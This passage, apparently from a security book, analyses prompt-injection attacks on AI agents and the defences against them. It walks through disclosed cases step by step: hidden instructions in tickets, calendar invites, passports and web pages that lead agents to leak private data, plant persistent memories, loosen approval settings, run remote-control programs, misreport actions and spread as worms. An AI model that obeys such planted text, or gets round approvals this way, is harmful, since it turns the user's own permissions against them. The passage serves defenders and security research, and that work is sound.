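Removing tag characters before text reaches the model breaks almost nothing except a few flag emoji. Removing zero-width characters would damage more legitimate text. Hindi and other languages written in Indic scripts use the zero-width joiner to shape letters, and the same character joins several pictures into one in many emoji. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, one of the two characters in Graves' binary code, in everyday words.

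Graves recommends filtering for the patterns of known encodings instead of whole categories of characters. The length of a run of invisible characters is a good clue. A hidden "cat" takes 24 zero-width characters in a row, and ordinary text seldom has more than one or two. Rehberger's scanner flags runs of more than ten tag characters, so it ignores the Scottish flag emoji, which contains a shorter run. It also flags any file with more than 100 tag characters in total, because an attacker could split an instruction into shorter runs.

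Displaying invisible characters leaves the text intact, but it only helps if someone looks at them. In Rehberger's test of Google's coding agent Jules, a task description on GitHub contained an invisible instruction to add a backdoor. Jules wrote a plan that included the backdoor in plain words, then approved the plan automatically. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reports no fix as of August 2025.

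A filter can't simply remove all Base64, because developers use it every day in attachments, images and keys. The login token in the Jira attack was also written in a form of Base64. A filter could decode such strings and check the result, but it would have to handle nested encodings like the one in the PDF. Graves also proposes treating an agent's attempts to decode invisible characters as suspicious. This would cause few false alarms with tags, but a great many if extended to Base64.

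### Whose job it is

OpenAI blocks tag text for everyone who uses its models, and in August 2025 Rehberger knew of no other vendor that did. Consistent with this, Graves found that GPT-5.2 followed tag text in 0.1% of runs, even though many of those runs supplied hints and Python. With the same help, it followed zero-width binary about 70% of the time. Graves suspects that the cause is a difference between the companies' tokenizers. A filter that deletes tags before the model receives them would explain the result equally well, but that filter would not cover zero-width binary.

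When Rehberger reported the problem in early 2024, Anthropic did not consider it a vulnerability, which left developers who build on Claude to deal with it. Amazon fixed Amazon Q by 8 August 2025, about a month after his report, and issued no public advisory. The software company Sourcegraph also fixed its coding agent, as Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes. By 10 February 2026, Claude Code had begun to detect and refuse tags in the altered skill, but the Claude website still did not. Rehberger could not tell whether the change was a deliberate defence.

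Google accepted Rehberger's report about Gemini as a valid bug in February 2024, when its models were worse at following tags. Gemini 2.5 often followed them, yet a year and a half after the report Google had still not blocked them in the model itself. When the security company FireTail reported the weakness again in September 2025, Google declined to act and classified it as social engineering, according to BeyondMachines. The term fits badly because social engineering normally means tricking a person, and here the person has nothing to see.

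If model makers leave the filtering to developers, every developer has to learn about tags and write the same few lines of code, and users are exposed when a developer doesn't. The best argument for leaving it to them is that some applications, such as a scanner that looks for hidden instructions, need the raw text. Rehberger proposed that Anthropic let developers choose which characters a model accepts. If tags were blocked unless a developer asked for them, the scanner would still work and other applications would need no filter of their own.

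## Instructions that make the assistant use its other tools

The attacker behind the Jira ticket could only send an email, but Cursor's agent could search the company's code because the developer had given it access for ordinary work. In attacks like this, the agent uses the user's permissions to carry out an outsider's request.

### The confused deputy

This problem had a name in computer security, the confused deputy, long before language models could use tools. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. When one user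 named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

The compiler had permissions from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. When it opened a file, it could not specify which permission it was using, and either one was enough. Hardy saw no good way to fix this by checking file names, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two.

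Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file could still type its name, but would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

An email assistant matches the compiler part by part:

| | Hardy's compiler | An email assistant |
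|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| The authority | The company's permission to write in the directory | The user's access to the mailbox |
| The source of the request | Someone running the compiler | The sender of an email that the agent reads |
| What nobody checks | Which permission the compiler is relying on | Whose request the agent is carrying out |

An agent is in one respect harder to secure than Tymshare's compiler, because the user's request and the attacker's are both text in one context, and the model may not separate them. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the compiler wrote statistics and which part wrote debugging output, and lacked only a way to specify this to the operating system. Capabilities alone would not solve the agent's problem. The attacker's email doesn't give the agent a capability for the mailbox, but the agent already holds the user's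 and can use it for either request. Software outside the model would have to keep the two requests apart, as designs that separate reading from acting try to do.

### Added calls, changed arguments and planted conditions

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. This normally takes two tool calls, one to read the file and one to make the payment. An instruction planted in the invoice can interfere in three ways:

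- It can add or replace a call, so that the agent also emails the user's bank statements to the attacker.
- It can change an argument, so that the agent makes the payment to the attacker's account.
- It can plant a condition, so that the agent pays the plumber correctly and emails the bank statements only if the user later asks about tax.

Chang and colleagues treat conditions as a separate dimension because a conditional instruction can either add a tool call or change an argument.

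A client that locks its list of tools before the agent opens the invoice would block the email but not the payment to the attacker, because that payment uses the expected tools in the expected order. To catch the payment, the client would have to get the plumber's account number from somewhere other than the invoice, such as the record of an earlier payment. Checking only tool names also misses an extra call to a tool already on the list, such as a second payment.

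*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack on a database agent. A file description on the tool server contained an instruction to negate the user's search condition. When the user asked for everyone with access to door C, the agent searched for people whose door was not C and reported that it had completed the task. An uncompromised agent might have made any of the same calls. Someone using the list to cancel door passes would have cancelled the wrong ones. This was a research demonstration, and the paper reports no fix.

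Some defences test for injections by giving the agent a substitute task while the suspicious text is in its context, then watching for odd behaviour. Chang and colleagues point out that a planted instruction stays inactive if it depends on a condition the test does not meet. The attacker can also choose a condition that makes the tool call look natural, such as the user asking the agent to send an email.

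### Counting leak paths

Leaking private data requires one tool that reads the data and another that sends it out. Suppose a client has three tools that read private data (from mail, files and a calendar) and three that can send data out (by email, web request and chat message). Any reading tool can be paired with any sending tool, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 two-step paths for a leak. If the user connects another server with one tool of each kind, there are 4 × 4 = 16.

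The number of tools has grown by a third, from six to eight, while the number of paths has grown by 78%. Only one of the seven new paths lies entirely within the new server, so someone who reviewed that server in isolation would miss the other six. Three of those six carry the new server's data out through the old sending tools, and three carry the user's older data out through the new server's sending tool.

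The calculation assumes that:

- each tool either reads or sends, but not both
- every sending tool accepts whatever any reading tool returns
- the attacker can receive data from every sending tool
- the client allows every combination.

These assumptions may not hold in real clients. If one of the four sending tools can post only to a company's private channel, it is no use to an outsider, and four of the 16 paths disappear. The count also doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, and an attacker needs only one path. But it shows why reviewing tools one at a time becomes less effective as users connect more of them.

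The attacker's text also has to reach the agent, so *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes chains with three steps. In its example, a user asks for recent posts about a security conference, and the agent retrieves one that contains a planted instruction. The agent then reads a settings file that contains the user's keys and emails the file to the attacker. None of the tools is malicious, and the attacker does not need to know in advance how the user has set up the client.

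Zhao and colleagues also examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers and found that 1,062 of the tools (8.7%), spread over 370 servers (27.2%), could be used in such an attack. These figures measure how common such tools are, not how often a complete attack would work. They may understate a typical user's exposure, because tools that read mail or files are among the ones people most want.

### Zapier and Chat with Code

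In 2023 ChatGPT could use plugins, which were tools made by other companies. Rehberger noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin, though the user had asked only to open the page. The search was fairly harmless, but Zapier's plugin could read a user's email and act in many of their other accounts.

In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, the user asked ChatGPT to open the attacker's page with a browsing plugin. Following instructions on the page, ChatGPT fetched the user's latest email through Zapier, summarised it in 20 words and added the summary to a URL on the attacker's server. The browsing plugin then requested that URL, which sent the summary to the attacker.

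The planted text also told ChatGPT not to ask for permission, because the model sometimes asked on its own. Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to authenticate. Without authentication, the attacker could have told ChatGPT to open the confirmation link. Rehberger later described this fix as a confirmation before sending an email. If it covered only sending, it would not have stopped the original attack, which read an email and leaked it through a web request.

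Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a command to a site where the visitor is logged in. The older attack mainly threatens operations that change something, but Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* explains that with ChatGPT, operations that only read data are also at risk, because ChatGPT receives the data and can send it on.

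Chat with Code was a plugin for working with GitHub, a site where developers keep code in projects called repositories. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that a malicious web page could use the plugin to make all of a user's private repositories public. Anyone could then download the code from GitHub, so the attack didn't need a second step to send it anywhere. Someone who counted only the tools that read data and the tools that send it would have missed this attack.

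OpenAI's rules for its plugin store required plugins to get the user's confirmation before acting, but Rehberger found that OpenAI did not seem to enforce them. Of the 445 plugins in the store, 51 used OAuth, which lets a program act in someone's account. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little response. Then a user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue without being asked, apparently by accident and with no attacker involved. A later discussion of the report on a popular technology forum led OpenAI to remove the plugin within hours because it did not require confirmation. OpenAI later dropped plugins entirely.

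### The GitHub server

The plugin attacks started on a web page and ended in a different service. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that one official, well-made tool server could be enough. On GitHub, anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public repository and several private ones, who had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's tool server. The attack went as follows:

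1. The attacker files an issue containing an instruction on the public repository.
2. The user asks Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Claude reads the planted issue, then reads the user's private repositories.
4. Claude puts what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very new at the time.

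DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* quotes Willison, who calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". GitHub's server provided all three. Checking tool names would have helped little, because an agent reads private and public repositories with the same tools. The calls differ in an argument, the repository's name. If the user had asked Claude to fix the issues, even the pull request would have been an expected step.

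Invariant Labs wrote that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked this attack but would also hinder anyone whose work spans several.

GitHub has since been able to do more on its side than that suggests. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted server would block tool calls that put secrets, such as keys, into public repositories, though it would probably not recognise a salary as a secret. In December, GitHub described a "lockdown mode", which shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the repository. This keeps out a stranger's issue, although DevClass had called a similar proposal crude because it would also filter out many useful contributions. According to the security company Aikido, errors in the mode's permission checks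 could let a stranger's content through until version 1.0.3.

### Approval prompts and "always allow"

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each call to the GitHub server. A user who had asked about a public repository could have stopped the attack by refusing a request to read a private one. But Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. DevClass adds that confirmation prompts protect users only if they check the details each time, which becomes burdensome when an agent makes many calls. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists this consent fatigue as a separate threat.

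A user who chooses "Always allow" has seen only one call, but the permission also covers later calls they haven't seen. If the client ties the permission to the tool rather than to the arguments, a user who grants it while reading a public repository also grants it for every private one. The permission then has the same weakness as a check on tool names. A narrower option, such as always allowing reads from the current repository, would save most of the clicks and still stop the attack.

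Some tool calls run without asking the user for approval. Claude Desktop exempted Anthropic's built-in tools, and ChatGPT did not ask before saving something to its memory. Actions replaced ChatGPT's plugins, and the developer of an action can mark it as consequential, which makes ChatGPT ask the user first. Whether ChatGPT asks can therefore depend on a developer the user has never heard of.

A tool call that runs without the user's approval can also compromise a later call that the user does approve. The Hacker News describes a flaw in Cursor (CVE-2026-22708) that let an injected instruction use simple commands, which the editor trusted automatically, to change settings that other programs rely on. When the user then approved a harmless-looking command, it ran the attacker's code. Reading the approval prompt carefully would not have helped, because it showed the exact command that ran.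 The Hacker News does not mention a fix.

### The user's own calendar

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini that leaked data through the victim's own calendar. The attacker sent the victim a meeting invitation with an instruction in its description. The instruction took effect only when the victim asked Gemini about their schedule and Gemini read the invitation. Gemini then summarised the victim's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless answer. According to Miggo, many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event.

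Rules about web addresses could not have stopped this attack, because it did not need Gemini to open one. Scanning for suspicious wording would also have been difficult. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo as saying that the planted text was plausible as a user's own request, since people ask assistants to summarise meetings and create events. Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it, but neither news report explains the fix.

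An earlier talk, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, had already demonstrated 15 attacks on Gemini's assistants that began with a calendar invitation. Miggo's attack showed that an attacker could also use a calendar to get data out. A developer listing an assistant's outbound channels might include email and web requests but overlook the calendar. The list should include anything that the assistant can write to and an outsider can read, such as a shared document or a ticket.

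### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents each have a few tools and can pass tasks to one another. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested what this allowed an ordinary employee to do. Using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's, Costello filed a ticket with an instruction to copy the text of another ticket into the new one, with the help of other agents if necessary.

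An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but it found a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the confidential ticket into the employee's own ticket, where the employee could read it. In other tests, the agents emailed data out of the company or gave an attacker's account an administrator's role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

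By default, the agents act with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow also put agents in the same team automatically and made them available to one another. The first agent could therefore bring about more than its own tools allowed, so a count of leak paths should include the whole team's tools.

AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which a user reviews each action before it happens, for any tool that can change records or send email. Administrators can undo this without realising it, because one system setting, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one does. AppOmni also suggests dividing agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call one that edits records.

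ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as intended. It made its documentation clearer and emailed customers about the risk, but in early 2026 the feature was still on by default, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello thinks customers should have to switch it on. ServiceNow has a reason to leave it on by default, because cooperation between specialised agents is much of what it sells, and having a person approve each step would remove much of the benefit.

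Each agent may be working "as designed". Hardy wrote that the compiler's code for producing debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler received an extra permission. Similarly, each Now Assist agent can do its job properly while together they show an employee a ticket that the company's access rules bar that employee from seeing. Companies set those rules to keep the ticket private, so Costello's proposal seems the better default. A company that wants its agents to cooperate could still turn the feature on after reading about the risk.

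### Return-to-tool attacks on databases

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, a May 2026 report from the security company Trend Micro, Park uses the term "return-to-tool" for an injection that makes an agent use its authorised tools against the people it works for. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker builds an exploit from pieces of a program's own code. The definition also fits the Zapier case of 2023, although Park presents this as a new class of attack. The newer contribution is in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, which describes demonstrations on agents connected to databases.

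In one test, an agent answered customers' support tickets using a database that also contained login tokens. The tool server was supposed to prevent writes by starting each query in read-only mode, but it accepted several commands at once, so a query could end that mode and then write to the database. A planted ticket got the agent to read the tokens and post them as a comment that the customer could see.

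The flaw had been public since August 2025, but a packaged copy of the server, with more than 100,000 downloads, was still available on the software-sharing site Docker Hub in early 2026. TrendAI reported the copy on 28 January 2026, and Docker then removed it. This attack broke the read-only rule, although TrendAI concludes that its attacks violated no policies. A server without the flaw would have prevented the agent from posting the tokens this way.

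The second test used a database that the agent was allowed to edit. Text planted in a ticket got the agent to encrypt every customer's email address with a function built into the database, using a password chosen by the attacker. Customers could no longer log in by email. The agent then set the ticket's priority, which was its job, and reported only that. TrendAI needed seven versions of the planted text to get a reliable one, and reproduced the attack with six models from three companies, all from 2025 or earlier. It reports no fix, and argues that newer models may refuse particular wordings but the underlying problem would remain.

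The third test is closest to Hardy's story, because the attacker was the person using the service. TrendAI built a system like those banks use to check customers' identities. A customer uploaded a picture of a passport, software extracted the text, and an agent copied the details into a database. Customers could see only their own record, but the agent could read and change all of them using authority that belonged to the company, as it had at Tymshare. Text hidden in the passport picture got the agent to copy other customers' details into the attacker's record, which the system then displayed for the attacker to confirm.

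To limit such damage, TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* recommends, among other measures, that a person approve risky database operations. The approval prompt should show the actual command, the table and the number of rows affected, not only the agent's summary, since the injection can shape that too. In the encryption test, the summary mentioned only the ticket's priority, but the command would have shown a change to every customer's email address.

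TrendAI would reserve these prompts for unusual operations, such as changes to many rows at once, so that reviewers do not start approving everything. This would have caught the encryption but might well have missed the passport attack, in which the agent read a table it was allowed to read and wrote to a single record it was supposed to fill in.

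## False answers, refusals, lasting changes and code execution

The encryption attack on TrendAI's test database locked customers out without sending any data to the attacker. Many other injections also aim at something other than theft. The simplest make an assistant give a wrong answer, which can work even when the assistant can only read a document and answer questions about it.

### False answers

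An attacker who wants an invoice summary to report $50 instead of $500 needs a client that puts the invoice in the model's context and shows the user the model's answer, as any summariser does. The attack needs no outbound channel because it doesn't have to send data out. It succeeds if the user believes the figure.

Limits on tool use don't stop this attack because reporting a total was part of the task. A filter that removes instructions from documents may not reliably catch it either, since a genuine invoice can state that an earlier total was wrong and only $50 is due.

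Rehberger suggests that assistants cite their sources and that developers look for ways to highlight text that comes unchanged from a source. A citation lets the user check the total, but checking takes much of the time the summary should have saved. Highlighting could mislead the user here, because the attacker's instruction contains the figure $50 and a simple text match would mark it as coming from the invoice.

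To deliver a scam message, an attacker also needs only a client that displays the answer. The security company Permiso's report *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes a routine-looking email that contained an instruction for Microsoft's Copilot. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot wrote a normal one and added a security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link. An attacker can hide such an instruction from the reader with ordinary formatting.

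Permiso tried this in three places where Copilot summarises email. When the email was little more than a blunt instruction, Copilot detected it and refused to write a summary. With a longer, more realistic email, the results varied:

- Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included parts of the planted text.
- The Copilot pane beside the message usually ignored the instruction or refused, but it complied in some email programs.
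- Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's message.

Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust emails but not Copilot's summaries. It reports no test with readers, but the argument is plausible because the alert appears in Microsoft's interface and Copilot's usual style. In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their content into the link, which turned the scam into a data leak.

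Microsoft reproduced the problem (CVE-2026-26133) in January 2026 and finished rolling out its fix on 11 March. It had traced the problem partly to how some email programs displayed content and handled links. A fix limited to links would not stop a false alert that gives a phone number instead of a link, like the one in Google Docs.

An attacker can also choose who sees the false text if the client gives the model the user's identity. Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to the user's name, job title and manager, and Rehberger showed that an email could contain an instruction that takes effect only for a particular person. If a chief executive received a false summary and forwarded the email to the security team, the team's Copilot could summarize it correctly.

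According to Rehberger's 2024 survey, vendors' usual response to false output was a notice that AI makes mistakes. The notice appears under both correct and false answers, so it doesn't help the user tell them apart.

### Refusals, loops and running costs

Making an assistant refuse is about as easy as making it give a false answer. Rehberger demonstrated this with email summaries in Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and in Copilot. The user loses little, since they can still read the email. The damage could be greater where nobody is watching, for example if an agent sorts a company's support tickets overnight and one ticket makes it stop.

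An attacker can cause an endless loop if the client runs tools repeatedly without asking the user. The attacker plants an instruction in a tool's result to call the same tool again, and each call returns the same instruction. When Rehberger tried this on ChatGPT, OpenAI had already limited such loops to 10 calls.

Long loops are expensive because the model reprocesses the whole context in every round. If each tool result adds 1,000 tokens, the results alone make the model read 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 500n(n + 1) tokens over n rounds. Ten rounds come to 55,000 tokens and 100 rounds to about 5 million. The bill grows more slowly than the token count if the model's provider charges less for text it has already processed. The assistant's operator often pays this bill, so an attacker's goal can be simply to run up costs.

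Rehberger recommends limiting the length and running time of each request and the number of requests each user can make. A cap of 10 calls suits a chatbot but would stop an agent from finishing a long programming task that needs hundreds. A spending limit for each task would suit such an agent better, though an attacker could still waste the full amount.

### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection can make a lasting change only if the client keeps data between conversations and lets the model write to it. Many assistants have a memory, a list of notes about the user that the client adds to new conversations. If an injected instruction gets the model to save a note, the attacker's text can appear in later conversations, even long after the user has deleted the original document. Brodt and colleagues regard a saved note as stronger than a planted email, which comes back only when a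 search finds it.

Saving a note can also erase the record of where it came from. Suppose a client labels a stranger's email as untrusted and doesn't let anything in it trigger an outgoing message. The memory tool stores one sentence from the email, such as a rule to copy every invoice to a certain address, but doesn't store the label. The next day, the client places that sentence among the user's real preferences.

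Chang and colleagues point out that a defence based on sources must therefore also control what the model saves and how the client reuses it. For example, the client could store each note's origin with its text and keep applying the original restrictions.

In 2024, ChatGPT gained a memory feature that saved notes without the user's approval. That May, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false notes. OpenAI closed the report, calling the problem a model safety issue rather than a security concern. One planted note made ChatGPT refuse to answer anything in later conversations.

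Rehberger then combined memory with the old image leak in ChatGPT's new Mac app, which lacked the url_safe check on image addresses. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows a web page planting a memory that made ChatGPT add an invisible image to its answers, with the conversation in the image's address. After reading that page once, ChatGPT kept sending the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, even in new conversations.

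OpenAI fixed the Mac application in September 2024 by closing the image route, which stopped the spying. Web pages and documents could still plant memories, so false memories and persistent refusals remained possible.

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness a year later (CVE-2026-24299). Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes the attack:

1. The attacker gives the user a document that looks like a biography of Albert Einstein, with an instruction in the middle.
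2. The user asks for a summary. Copilot writes a normal one and asks whether it was helpful.
3. The user answers yes or no. In either case, Copilot saves a note that the user wants passwords and codes displayed in a web-page preview that uses a font from the attacker's site.
4. In a later conversation, the user pastes in a password. Copilot writes the preview and puts the password into the font's address.
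5. The browser requests the font, and the attacker reads the password in the server's log.

The question in the second step delays the save until the user has written something, a technique Rehberger calls delayed tool invocation. It sometimes defeats a control that requires a sign of the user's intent, but more often it gets past the model's caution. The font was necessary because the preview removed image tags and Microsoft's CSP limited where images could come from but restricted fonts less.

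The user could notice a small line saying "Memory updated". Microsoft had turned the feature on by default for companies, and its documentation stated in April 2026 that the audit log did not record changes to memory. A company that learned of the attack would therefore have had no audit record of those changes to help it identify the affected employees.

Microsoft reported the memory problem fixed in December 2025 and the font leak fixed on 5 March 2026. The entry in GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists no exploitation. Rehberger thinks the memory fix probably consists of further training and filtering. If so, the fix makes planting a memory harder but doesn't rule it out.

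Planted memories are also hard to remove. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* covers the later flaw in Microsoft's consumer Copilot, which Microsoft has since patched. Planted notes reportedly survived password changes, forced sign-outs and re-registration of the device. Those steps lock out an intruder who has stolen a password, but the planted note is stored in the account's own data, so someone has to find it and delete it.

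Rehberger proposes that an assistant save a memory automatically only if the user's own message clearly asks for it, and otherwise suggest the memory and wait for an answer. The suggestion would have to show the full text of the memory. In the Einstein attack, the user's yes or no was an answer to a different question.

### Running programs on the user's computer

Code execution requires a client that can run commands or operate a computer. It is the most serious outcome for a single user because the attacker's program, once running, no longer depends on the model and can do whatever that user's account allows.

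In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Computer Use, which let Claude control a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and running commands. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes a web page with a one-sentence request to download and run a "support tool". The tool was a program that gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

Claude had balked at Rehberger's first attempts, which used commands to download the file, but it clicked an ordinary link without objection. When it couldn't find the downloaded file, it searched the disk, made the file executable and ran it. The page had asked only for the download and the launch, so Claude worked out the search and the permission change by itself. An agent's skill at overcoming obstacles can therefore help an attacker as well as its user. Anthropic's documentation already warned of such attacks, and Embrace The Red describes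 no fix.

Many clients ask the user before running a command, but this protects the user only if the agent cannot disable the check. In the editor VS Code, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot asked before running commands but could edit project files without asking. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, one of those files could contain a setting that approves every action automatically. An injected instruction in a source file or web page got Copilot to add this setting, which took effect at once, and then run the attacker's command.

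Rehberger reported this flaw (CVE-2025-53773) on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in its August updates. Another researcher had also reported it. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025), which reproduces the advisory's details, gives it a severity of 7.8 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited.

Attackers can exploit the same design through other files, such as a project's list of tool servers. Developers often use several agents in one folder, so one agent could loosen the settings of another. Rehberger suggests that the user approve every edit before the editor saves it, which would slow work on large changes. Blocking agents from all settings files would be less disruptive, but the list of such files would grow with each new agent.

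In the attack on Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, each of two web pages supplied half of the instructions. Devin works on its own machine and has a tool that makes a program on that machine reachable from the internet, so that a user can try out a website under construction. Devin refused Rehberger's first attempts to misuse the tool. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* explains how splitting the task got around this:

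1. The first page gets Devin to start a web server that offers all the files on its machine, then to visit the second page.
2. The second page gets Devin to open that server to the internet and to send its public address to the attacker inside an image address.

Starting a local server and opening it for a test are both routine in web development. Chang and colleagues note that a filter that checks each page separately may miss an attack that is dangerous only when the pages are combined. A filter might still have caught this attack, because the second page also contained an instruction to send an address to a stranger's site.

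Rehberger reported the problem on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report but did not answer questions about a fix, and Rehberger published the details after more than 120 days. The recommended fix was an approval step outside the chat for sensitive tools, so the decision would not depend on the model.

### Spread between assistants

An injection can spread without any code execution if it tells the assistant to copy it and the assistant's output reaches other assistants. In 2024 researchers built Morris II, an experimental worm for email assistants. Each assistant stored incoming mail and searched it when writing replies. A search could therefore bring a planted email into the assistant's context, and the assistant would copy it into a new message along with private details from other emails.

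The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the former energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The private details went to the next recipients in the chain, not necessarily to the attacker.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple condition for such growth. If each contact passes on the infection with probability p, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one contacts more than 1/p others. If p is one in five, for example, each infected assistant would have to send more than five messages to uninfected assistants. The condition assumes that p stays the same from one generation to the next, which is hard to achieve because models tend to reword what they pass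 on.

Later experiments tested agents with more permissions. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the unmodified OpenClaw agent on an isolated network. Their worm got an agent to write the injected instruction into a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, and then to pass it on in group chats. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of the trials where it spread through a malicious skill. The attacking agent could keep sending persuasive follow-ups, so these are not success rates for a single message. One version only wasted the victim's computing power and model tokens.

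The infection passed through up to five agents in a row, and it usually stopped because a model had garbled the text. Running OpenClaw in its built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls that would break the infection cycle.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a way to spread instructions without garbling them. Each simulated user had a private assistant with a memory, and the assistants communicated only through files that their users exchanged. An infected assistant remembered to send each new file to the attacker's server, which added a clean copy of the instructions. In the larger simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants and passed through as many as eight. Blocking outside connections prevents the server from adding clean copies, so the assistants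 have to reproduce the instructions from memory, with losses at each step.

Papadopoulos and colleagues are less alarmed. They tried to spread harmless and harmful ideas among agents working on a coding project. An idea called "AI supremacy" spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and two other models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily. Ideas also changed as they spread. In one chain, a message favouring American dominance became a note about depending on Linux. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

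The results probably differ because the attacks did. The coding agents received open appeals to adopt a cause, while the AgentWorm instructions resembled routine setup steps. A warning about contagious ideas may do little against an instruction to run every file through a certain service, so the near-immunity may not extend to attacks like AgentWorm.

The Hacker News reported in August 2026 that there was no evidence of successful spread outside tests. A review of archived posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had found several attempts to spread instructions from agent to agent, all unsuccessful.

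### Spread through software projects

An injection can also reach many people through software they install, which is called a supply-chain attack. This can happen when an agent works inside a build pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes a program. The agent may read bug reports from strangers while holding the pipeline's permissions.

Red Hot Cyber describes a vulnerability called PromptPwnd in GitHub and GitLab pipelines. An injected instruction could get an AI agent to reveal confidential information or change the pipeline's steps. Affected agents included Google's Gemini CLI, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Brodt and colleagues list a 2025 demonstration in which Trail of Bits used a GitHub issue to get GitHub Copilot to insert a backdoor that could pass human review.

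Both cases show how a stranger's text could affect published software. Neither account identifies a tampered release that reached users or gives a figure for the actual harm. The potential harm depends mostly on how many people install the program, and it is much smaller if the pipeline's agent isn't allowed to publish.

### The comparison with malware

Brodt and colleagues propose the name "promptware" for text, images or audio that attackers design to act like malware when a model processes them. They argue that the older comparison with SQL injection understates the danger, because a SQL injection attack mostly stays inside the database, while a prompt injection can use every permission of the application around the model.

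The comparison works well for planted memories and worms. A malicious memory resembles a program that starts whenever the computer does, and a security team has to remove it as well as the document that delivered it. If the injected text copies itself, one successful attack can lead to many. A developer who thinks only about filtering incoming text may overlook both problems.

Prompt injection works less well for remote control. Only two of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues examined achieved remote control through prompts alone. In one, a planted memory made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new orders from a page on GitHub. The other was the Reprompt attack on Copilot, which lasted only for a session. In other cases, including the one with Claude Computer Use, the injection installed conventional malware, which then provided the remote control. Ordinary security software can look for such malware.

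The definition is also so broad that it could cover a sentence that makes an assistant misreport an invoice, even though the sentence installs nothing and leaves nothing behind after the answer. Calling the sentence malware would suggest that the user should scan the computer for an infection, when they need to check the invoice total.

Prompt injections differ from malicious programs most in reliability. A malicious program usually does the same thing each time on the same machine, whereas Brodt and colleagues describe the outcome of an injection as non-deterministic. If an attack needs five steps and each independently works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 33% of the time. A text worm also has no fixed form for a scanner to recognise, because models reword it as they copy it.

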